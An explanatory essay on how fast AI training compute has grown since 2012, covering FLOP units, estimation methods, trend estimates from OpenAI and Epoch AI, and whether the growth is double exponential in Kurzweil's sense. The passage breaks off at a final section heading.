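# The growth of AI training compute since 2012: how fast it is, whether it is double exponential, and why people misjudge it

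## Training compute and the shapes that growth can take

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is the easiest input to AI progress to measure, since improvements in algorithms and data are much harder to track. The training compute of the largest models has grown about four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a public database of AI models. Growth by a constant factor each year is exponential. Commentators often make the stronger claim that the growth is "double exponential", a phrase that the futurist Ray Kurzweil applied to computing well before the present boom. Both terms have exact meanings. A quantity that quadruples in its first year reaches 256 times its starting value after four years if the growth is exponential, but it can reach a billion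 times its starting value if the growth is double exponential.

### What a training run is and what the count includes

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which are very large formulas containing adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Training is the search for good values of these parameters. The computer puts an example through the network (the forward pass) and compares the output with the desired one. It then works back through the network to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass) and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats these steps over the whole dataset, sometimes more than once. A training run is the entire process, and for the largest models it can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

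Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Many chips do this in one step, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the institute fills in its database, counts it as two FLOP, as manufacturers do when they state the speed of their chips. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, although it takes fewer computing resources. For some older models that worked with whole numbers, it records integer operations instead. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early and influential analysis of the trend, also ignored precision and acknowledged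 that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. A developer who moves to lower precision can therefore get more FLOP out of the same chips, and the extra operations count in full.

What the compute count includes is partly a matter of convention. It covers one model, so it leaves out the developer's other experiments and inference, the running of the finished model for users. Epoch AI includes the training of any earlier base model on which the developers built, but puts fine-tuning, a later round of training that adapts a model to particular tasks or behaviour, in a separate column. Yet Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a page that republishes the same database, carries a description from Epoch AI that defines the total as "pretrain + finetune". This inconsistency matters more as developers shift more of the work to the later stages of training. OpenAI's figure for Neural Architecture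 Search, a project in which a program looked for good network designs by trying them out, even includes the training of 12,800 candidate networks.

### An amount, a speed and a stock

A FLOP is a unit of amount, while FLOP/s (operations per second) is a unit of speed. The relation is that of distance to speed on a road: nobody can work out how far a car went without knowing how long it drove. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for roughly 2,500 chip-days on the V100, a chip made by Nvidia. The V100 has a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Chips in a large run fall well short of their top speed because they wait for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI assumed that these reached 30% of it. The sum is then

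2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

At the same utilisation, 250 chips would perform that amount in ten days and 25 chips in a hundred.

OpenAI preferred to measure training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP (OpenAI rounds it to 10^20). Like the kilowatt-hour, it multiplies a rate by a time. Training ImageGPT took about 94 petaflop/s-days.

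The abbreviations regularly cause errors. Some dictionaries define a flop as an operation and others as an operation per second, and the plural "FLOPs" looks almost the same as "FLOPS", the older way of writing the speed. Even in OpenAI's calculations for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network where its trend begins, "PF" stands for the speed of a graphics card in one line and the total number of operations in the next. A forum post titled *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* recommends writing FLOP for the amount and FLOP/s for the speed.

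Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) put the largest training run known in January 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A single high-end graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 3090, would need more than 45,000 years at full capacity to do the same work.

The world's stock of AI chips is a separate measure, which analysts usually state in H100-equivalents: the combined speed of all the chips divided by the speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled during that year. Only part of this goes into training any one model. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the chips in operation for all its research, training and inference. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of new chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about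 sixfold in 2023.

So a report that "AI compute doubles every nine months" can be right about new chips but wrong about training runs, which have grown faster. In 2018, OpenAI explicitly chose to track the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because it thought this number was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

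### Growth factors, doubling times and Moore's law

There are several ways to write down the same rate of growth. The growth factor, g, is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. If T is the doubling time in months, then g^(T/12) = 2, and taking logarithms gives

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

Growth by a factor of 4 a year therefore means a doubling time of 6.0 months, and a factor of 5 means 5.2 months. The formula for converting a doubling time to a yearly factor is g = 2^(12/T), so the 3.4-month doubling that OpenAI reported in 2018 is a factor of about 11.5 a year, which OpenAI described as roughly 10. Researchers also measure growth in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year, which is the base-10 logarithm of g. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard lets readers switch between the three measures and lists the growth of training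 compute for frontier language models as 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Growth in training compute is usually compared with Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) states the law as follows: the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip doubles roughly every two years. People often simplify this to a doubling of computing performance every two years, or growth of 41% a year, and this is the version used in comparisons with training compute.

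| Doubling time | Growth factor a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.41 | 0.15 | 32x |
| 6.0 months | 4 | 0.60 | about 1 million x |
| 5.2 months | 5 | 0.70 | about 10 million x |
| 3.4 months | 11.5 | 1.06 | about 40 billion x |

The doubling times in the 6.0-month and 5.2-month rows differ by less than a month, but after ten years the outcomes differ by a factor of nine.

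Rounding a slope before converting it to a doubling time can introduce an error. For the decades before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 21.3 months. But a slope of 0.2 converts to 18 months, which is the figure in their conclusion, while their abstract has 20. Most likely, the slope in their table is rounded and someone calculated the 18 months from it.

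### Five curves

In the formulas below, C is training compute, C0 its value at the start and t the time in years.

**Linear growth** adds the same amount every year: C = C0 + k × t.

**Exponential growth** multiplies by the same factor every year: C = C0 × g^t. The doubling time never changes.

**Super-exponential growth** is the general name for anything faster than that. The growth factor itself rises, and the doubling time gets shorter.

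**Double exponential growth** is a kind of super-exponential growth in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in C = a^(b^t), where a and b are both greater than 1. Each year, the logarithm of C is multiplied by b and the doubling time is divided by b. The largest known prime number has grown roughly this way since 1951, with its number of digits growing exponentially. Under ordinary exponential growth, the number of digits would increase by about the same amount each year.

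**Hyperbolic growth** is super-exponential growth that would become infinite at a specific date. The simplest form is C = K / (T − t), where T is now that date and K is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A double exponential stays finite at every date.

The differences are easiest to see if every curve grows by the same amount in its first year. Suppose each starts at 1 and reaches 4 after twelve months.

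| Curve | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Average doubling time in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 3 a year) | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | gets longer |
| Exponential (factor stays at 4) | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 6.0 months throughout |
| Factor doubles (4, 8, 16, 32) | 4 | 32 | 512 | 16,384 | 6.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.4 months |
| Double exponential: factor squares (4, 16, 256, 65,536) | 4 | 64 | 16,384 | 1,073,741,824 | 6.0, 3.0, 1.5, 0.75 months |
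| Hyperbolic | 4 | infinite after 16 months | – | – | each doubling takes half as long as the last |

In the row where the growth factor doubles each year, growth is super-exponential but much slower than double exponential. People mistake it for double exponential because the growth factor itself grows exponentially. Counting doublings shows the difference. A factor of 4 is two doublings, 8 is three, 16 is four and 32 is five, so each year brings just one more doubling than the last. After t years the quantity has doubled t(t + 3)/2 times, which is quadratic in t, whereas in double exponential growth the number of doublings grows exponentially. This happens when the factor squares each year. The yearly doublings are then 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 30 after four years and multiply the quantity by about a billion.

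(A small technicality: in C = a^(b^t) the starting value is a, which would tie the shape of the curve to the unit of measurement. A constant in front removes the problem. The double exponential in the table is C = (C0/4) × 4^(2^t).)

### How the curves look on a chart

On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, linear growth is a straight line, and the faster curves all look much alike, with a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. If each curve is drawn on its own chart one metre tall, with its fourth-year value at the top, the exponential curve is at 25 centimetres after the third year and the curve with the doubling factor is at about 3 centimetres. The double exponential is at 0.015 millimetres, too low to distinguish from zero by eye. But a reader with only one of these charts and no numbers would have trouble telling which kind of growth it shows.

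A logarithmic axis makes these shapes easier to tell apart. Equal distances on it stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Linear growth flattens, and any super-exponential curve bends upward. If the growth factor itself doubles at regular intervals, the bend is gentle and the curve is part of a parabola. A double exponential looks the way an ordinary exponential does on a linear axis, and taking a second logarithm straightens it. A hyperbolic curve steepens towards a vertical line on the date when it becomes infinite.

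An upward bend on a logarithmic chart is therefore evidence of super-exponential growth, but it does not show which kind. Over short periods even the bend is hard to see. After two years the exponential, the doubling-factor curve and the double exponential have reached 16, 32 and 64, so neighbouring curves differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI gives even the estimates it marks "Confident" a 90% confidence interval of a factor of three in either direction, so telling neighbouring curves apart requires estimates for many models over several years.

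### Why two exponentials do not make a double exponential

Training compute is a product of other quantities: the number of chips, the speed that each one achieves and the length of the run. If several of these grow exponentially at once, it can seem that the result must be something stronger than exponential. The algebra is short. If one quantity grows 4x a year and another 3x a year, their product after t years has grown by

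4^t × 3^t = (4 × 3)^t = 12^t.

This is an ordinary exponential that grows by a factor of 12 a year and doubles about every 3.3 months. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying two exponentials means adding two straight lines, which gives another straight line. The same holds for effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Multiplying by another steady exponential makes the line steeper but keeps it straight. The line curves upward only if the growth rate of at least one factor increases.

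Adding exponentials can mislead in the other direction. Suppose one part of a total starts at 100 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and quadruples every year. The total grows by a factor of 2.02 in the first year, when the slow part is much larger, and by a factor of 3.8 in the eleventh, when the fast part is much larger. The total bends upward on a logarithmic chart, although neither part's growth rate has changed. In the long run, it approaches plain exponential growth at 4x a year.

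## How training compute is estimated and how fast it has grown

Developers often release a model without publishing its training compute, so many points on a chart of the trend are outsiders' estimates. Analysts who know the network's design and the size of the dataset can count the operations. If they instead know which chips were used and how long the run lasted, they can multiply the chips' combined speed by the length of the run. When neither is public, they have to estimate compute from the model's test scores, which is less reliable.

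### Counting the operations

In the forward pass, each connection in a network needs one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Adding the backward pass triples the cost of each training example:

training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × passes over the dataset.

Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because the alternative usually requires guessing what share of the chips' peak speed the training run used. For a language model built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, the formula is 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the training data, where a token is a word or part of a word.

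Epoch AI works through the original transformer as an example. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token, and the researchers trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so the total is

300,000 × 25,000 × 3 × 3.1 × 10^8 ≈ 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

OpenAI had estimated 0.089 petaflop/s-days for the same model, or about 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, which is only 10% higher.

The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. This matters for "mixture of experts" models, which process each token with only a few of their many component networks. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion of them for any one token. Using the larger number would overstate its training compute more than tenfold.

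### Multiplying chips by time

The ImageGPT figure above comes from the hardware method. The method's weakness is that it depends on utilisation, the share of their top speed that the chips actually achieve, which developers seldom report. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large training runs, while OpenAI assumed 33% for graphics cards and 17% for ordinary processors, based on its own experience.

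The number format can matter even more, since many chips run several times faster at low precision. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on a single V100, but they did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits. According to Epoch AI, those missing details alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

AlexNet's developers disclosed enough for both methods. They trained on 1.2 million images and went through the set 90 times, and a forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds. OpenAI's count of the operations is

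1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

(Multiplying the figures as printed gives 4.9 × 10^17, so OpenAI probably rounded them after doing the sum.)

The developers also reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. With 5.5 days and a utilisation of 33%, the hardware method gives

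2 × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 × 86,400 s × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The two results differ by about 7%. This agreement is partly luck, because the 33% is an assumption. At 50%, the hardware estimate would have been 0.0088 petaflop/s-days. For Neural Architecture Search, OpenAI got 22 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 31 from chip time, a gap of about 40%. OpenAI confirmed most of its figures with the researchers who built the systems, and aimed to be correct within a factor of two to three.

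At least one of OpenAI's numbers relies on a much larger guess. For Google's Neural Machine Translation system (GNMT) of 2016, chip time was public only for the research version, so OpenAI had to estimate the compute for the production version. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and got 79 petaflop/s-days, which made GNMT one of the largest training runs of its time.

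### Working back from test scores

When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using many other models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score. To check the method, Epoch AI leaves out some of the benchmarks and sees whether the estimates stay about the same. It also considers anything known about the chips the developer had available.

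This method can overestimate compute because models also improve for other reasons. A developer with better algorithms or cleaner data gets a higher score from the same number of operations, so the curve suggests that the model used more compute than it did. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by comparing models of similar algorithmic efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it used only those at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

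### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates have a margin of a factor of 3. Its "Likely" estimates have a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 10 in either direction, and its "Speculative" estimates a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is "Speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the interval runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

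Researchers estimate the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the compute estimates on a logarithmic axis. Random errors of this size scatter the points around the line, but across hundreds of models they tend to cancel out and have little effect on its slope. Errors that all run in one direction and get larger over time would tilt the line. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased, but outsiders can't check this for models whose developers disclose nothing.

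The datasets are also not fully independent of one another. In 2018, OpenAI gave only upper limits for some systems that used little compute: less than 0.00045 petaflop/s-days for word2vec, a method for representing words as numbers, and less than 0.006 for the first generative adversarial network, an early image generator. Epoch AI's table lists 3.9 × 10^16 and 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP for these two, which are the same limits converted to FLOP, so the upper limits seem to have become estimates. Neither system is near the frontier, so this has little effect on the trend among the largest models.

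### From 15 systems to 123

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from an analysis that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018. They chose relatively well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough information to estimate it. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 systems in the analysis. The series runs from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between the two.

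Under this selection rule, the trend describes the projects that used the most compute rather than the whole field. OpenAI left the transformer out of the trend and listed it in an appendix of important results that had needed little compute. The transformer came out in the same year as AlphaGo Zero and used about 18,000 times less compute.

In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. Sevilla and colleagues count ten older papers in the addendum. Up to 2012, compute doubled about every two years. The older papers often omit details of the computers, so OpenAI aimed only for estimates of the right order of magnitude. It found little trace of the "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed.

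In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published a dataset of 123 milestone systems from 1952 onwards. They estimated that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, with a range of 17 to 29 months, but they had only 19 systems from that period.

For all 98 systems after 2010, the estimated doubling time of training compute is 5.6 months, with a range of 5.0 to 6.2. Starting the later period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes the estimate.

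Sevilla and colleagues also grouped "large-scale" models separately, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. These models used 10 to 100 times more compute than others of their time. Compute for the 16 models in this group doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1). The researchers chose these models by intuition and only afterwards found a statistical threshold that justified the choice. They aren't confident in the distinction, and say the apparent slowdown may be noise. Among record-setting models alone, they found equally fast growth before and after September 2015.

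### Notable models and frontier models

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It counted a model as notable if it had a paper with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance, or significant use in a product. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

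Between 2010 and May 2024, the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For frontier models, it grew 5.3x a year (4.9x to 5.7x). Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth as 4x to 5x a year. For notable models released since its previous update in February 2022, it estimated 4.4x a year, but with only two years of data the interval was 1.5x to 11.8x, too wide to show whether growth had sped up or slowed down.

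Both definitions have changed over the years. The current rules, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, raise the citation threshold to 5,000 and define significant use as more than a million monthly users. They also count a model as notable if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. This criterion comes close to selecting models by training compute, which is what the trend measures. AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards, cost far less than a million dollars, so the criterion mostly adds expensive models from recent years and may make the fitted line steeper.

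Epoch AI once described frontier models as the top five rather than the top ten. This difference matters less, because Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the largest model to the top 20 in 2024 and found fairly stable growth rates. The term "large-scale" has changed its meaning completely, and Epoch AI now uses it for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that some AI regulations also use.

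Epoch AI's more recent estimates are slightly higher. A regression on 428 notable models up to September 2025 gives growth of 4.7x a year (4.3x to 5.2x), although the headline above it still gives 4.4x. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates 5x a year (4x to 6x), based on the top five models, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
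|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 high-compute systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models (top 10) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | 2010–September 2025 | 4.7x | 5.4 months |
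| Epoch AI | Frontier language models (top 5) | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

### Why the doubling times differ

OpenAI's series has only 15 systems, so the last one, AlphaGo Zero, can change the estimated growth rate. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI's table now lists 6.5 × 10^20, over 200 times less. The lower figure may leave out the simulated games that generated AlphaGo Zero's training data, which used most of its compute. If the lower figure is used, compute grew only about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months rather than every 3.3.

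AlphaGo Zero also made later growth look slow. In a 2021 analysis described by Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had needed only 1.5 times more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI estimates that frontier compute has grown 3.3x a year since 2018 if AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master are included, and 4.2x if they are not. It prefers to exclude them because they are unusual examples of machine learning.

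The frontier also grew faster in the early years, so AlphaGo Zero can't explain the whole difference. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models grew 6.9x a year from 2010 to June 2020, compared with 4.2x a year since 2018. It suggests, without much confidence, that developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, because their small early experiments used far less computing power than they had available. OpenAI's data, from 2012 to 2018, come almost entirely from this faster period.

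The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are counted. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, nearly as fast as OpenAI's original trend. These models started with far less compute than the largest game-playing and vision systems and were catching up. After the top ten language models reached the overall frontier around mid-2020, their growth slowed to about 5x a year.

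Notable models include many small ones. In November 2022, DeepMind published Mogrifier RLSTM, a language model trained with 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, less than AlexNet used ten years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 the same month, and its training used an estimated 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 20 million times more. A trend line fitted to all notable models describes the average project, so the frontier figures are a better guide to the largest training runs.

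### What the AI Index reported

Many readers know these numbers from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) gave a doubling time of two years before 2012 and 3.4 months afterwards. Both figures are from OpenAI's addendum, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, was on the AI Index's steering committee.

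By 2025, the training compute of notable models was doubling about every five months. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) credits this figure to "new research", which is almost certainly Epoch AI's. The same list of findings reports that the price of running language models is falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, which is the range Epoch AI publishes.

The 2026 edition uses and cites Epoch AI's database as it stood on 12 February 2026. Its discussion of training compute describes a rise of several orders of magnitude but gives no doubling time. Its overview gives a growth rate of 3.3x a year since 2022 for "the computing power behind these models". That figure is the growth of the world's total stock of AI chips, though the phrase could easily be misread as referring to compute per training run.

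A factor of 3.3 a year is a doubling every seven months. The three editions give doubling times of 3.4, five and seven months, but these are not good evidence that the growth of training compute has slowed. The change between 2019 and 2025 comes largely from using a different dataset and a longer period, and the 2026 figure measures something else.

### Thirty doublings

The average rate over the whole period is easy to check from two models. AlexNet came out on 30 September 2012 and used about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 9 July 2025, used about 5.0 × 10^26. The ratio is

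5.0 × 10^26 / 4.7 × 10^17 ≈ 1.06 × 10^9 ≈ 2^30.

That is a billionfold increase, or thirty doublings, in 153 months. Compute doubled every 5.1 months on average, or grew about 5.1x a year.

Over so long a span, even a large error in the estimate at one end has little effect on the average doubling time. If the figure for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of 31, the error margin for Epoch AI's least precise category of estimates, the average would still lie between 4.4 and 6.1 months. Doubling times over shorter intervals are much more sensitive to such errors. The table below divides the span at three models that each held the record for training compute when released, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

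| Interval | Growth | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (September 2012) to GNMT (September 2016) | 14,000x | 13.8 | 3.5 months |
| GNMT to GPT-3 (May 2020) | 47x | 5.6 | 7.9 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 68x | 6.1 | 5.5 months |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 24x | 4.6 | 6.1 months |

The contrast between the first two rows depends partly on the guess in the GNMT estimate. If GNMT used a third of the estimated compute, the doubling times become 3.9 and 6.2 months. The last row is even less reliable, because GPT-4's compute could be 31 times higher than the central estimate, which would be more than Grok 4 used.

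### Where the record stops

Epoch AI's table of notable models with compute estimates ends in September 2025. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Someone may have trained a larger model since, but this record has no published estimate for one.

The table has no entry for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, though it includes two much smaller models that OpenAI released openly that month. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Both of the more reliable estimation methods depend on these figures. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. According to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency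 Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

The most likely reason is the shift from universities to companies. Industry produced 87 of the notable models of 2025, and academia produced one. Academics build their careers by publishing their methods, but a company that sells access to a model has good reason to keep the details from competitors. The most common way to release a model in 2025 was through an interface that lets customers use it without seeing how it works.

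This secrecy can also distort the measured trend. If the missing models are mostly the largest ones, a line fitted to the remaining models will understate recent growth.

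## Whether the growth is double exponential

Since the early 2010s, the training compute of the largest models has doubled every five to six months on average. That is very fast, but for the growth to be double exponential, the doubling time would also have to shrink by the same percentage every year. The phrase came into discussions of AI from Ray Kurzweil, who gave it a fairly exact meaning but was describing the price of computing, not the training of AI models.

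### Kurzweil's derivation

*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* reports that computing power per dollar took three years to double early in the twentieth century, two years by around 1950, and about one year by the early 2000s. Kurzweil attributes this to people devoting more resources to improving computers as computing becomes more cost-effective, which adds a "second level of exponential growth".

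The equations are in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the speed of computation per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c1 to c4 are constants. Kurzweil starts by assuming that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

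Here dW/dt is the knowledge gained per unit of time. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W, so W = W0 × e^(c1 × c2 × t).

If better computers help engineers design better computers, and nothing else changes, the result is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

The second exponential comes from spending. Kurzweil assumes that the resources for computing, N, also grow exponentially, and that they multiply the rate at which knowledge grows:

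N = c3 × e^(c4 × t)

dW/dt = c2 × N × V = c1 × c2 × c3 × e^(c4 × t) × W

W = W0 × exp((c1 × c2 × c3 / c4) × e^(c4 × t)), where exp(x) means e^x.

This is a double exponential because N, which grows exponentially, multiplies the growth rate of W. Every time the resources double, the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. Multiplying one exponential quantity by another would give only a steeper exponential.

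Kurzweil considered these assumptions conservative, because innovations often multiply one another's effects. But if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W², or to any power of W above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and thought the data matched a double exponential. He therefore proposed a weaker extra term, W × ln W, which he justified as a network effect and which also leads to a double exponential. (He prints the solution as exp(e^t), but dW/dt = W + W × ln W gives exp(e^t − 1), which has the same shape.) He chose this term partly because it reproduces the curve he saw in the data, so the second derivation isn't independent evidence for that curve.

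The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The doubling time of Kurzweil's curve is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The curve is double exponential, but only mildly, since its doubling time takes 57 years to halve. It also fits badly with his explanation. In his model, the doubling time halves whenever the resources for computing double, so those resources should have grown only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. He put them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. That would mean the world was spending nearly $300 billion a year on calculating machines in 1900, which is absurd. Resources must have grown far more than the model allows, and each doubling of them must have sped up progress much less than in the model.

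### Moore's law and the longer record

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi argues that Moore's law, the best-known evidence for steady doubling in computing, never accurately described the industry and survived because people kept changing what it meant. In 1965, Gordon Moore found that the number of components doubled every year on the chips with the lowest manufacturing cost per component. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and a doubling time of two years. By the 1980s, people were quoting a doubling time of 18 months for the number of transistors, and in the 1990s they applied it to processor power and then to computing power at a fixed cost.

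Tuomi also went through Moore's arithmetic from 1975. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 since 1959 and smaller components for a factor of 32, which together account for 640 components on a chip. Moore was trying to explain a chip with about 64,000 components, so he attributed the missing factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". The memory chip he used as his latest data point held only 16,384 bits.

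In a discussion of Tuomi's paper, the economist Arnold Kling noted that the data tend to show longer doubling times than popular versions of Moore's law, perhaps closer to three years. He thought this mattered a great deal for long-range predictions such as Kurzweil's. Over thirty years, doubling every 18 months produces a millionfold increase, while doubling every three years produces a thousandfold one.

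Kurzweil's theory can withstand part of this criticism because it doesn't depend on Moore's law holding. In his account, the acceleration comes from a whole sequence of technologies, each following an S-curve of slow growth, rapid growth, then levelling off. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors took over, and he expected another technology to replace flat silicon chips in turn. The investor Steve Jurvetson made the same case in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), which republished Kurzweil's chart as a double exponential that had held for more than a century. But Tuomi's complaint about selective data also applies to a chart like this, because its shape depends on which machines its maker chose to represent each decade.

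*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reduced this problem by using only record-setting technologies. It used six long data series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, most of which go back to the nineteenth century. It fitted four curves to each series: a simple exponential, an exponential with one change of slope, a hyperbolic curve and Kurzweil's double exponential.

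They ranked the curves mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances how well a curve fits against how complicated it is:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L.

L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the curve were correct. The number of adjustable parameters is k, and the number of data points is n. A lower score is better. The first term penalizes extra parameters because a curve with more of them can always fit the data more closely, including its random errors. With 100 data points, this term adds 4.6 to the score for each parameter.

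The simple exponential did not fit any of the six series, so the doubling times did shrink over the long run. The double exponential fit slightly worse than the exponential with one break and the hyperbolic curve, but Nagy and colleagues considered the differences among the three too small to determine which shape is right. The results are decent evidence that computing hardware improved faster than exponentially over a century or more, but they don't show how much hardware people use to train one AI model.

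### What people mean when they apply it to AI

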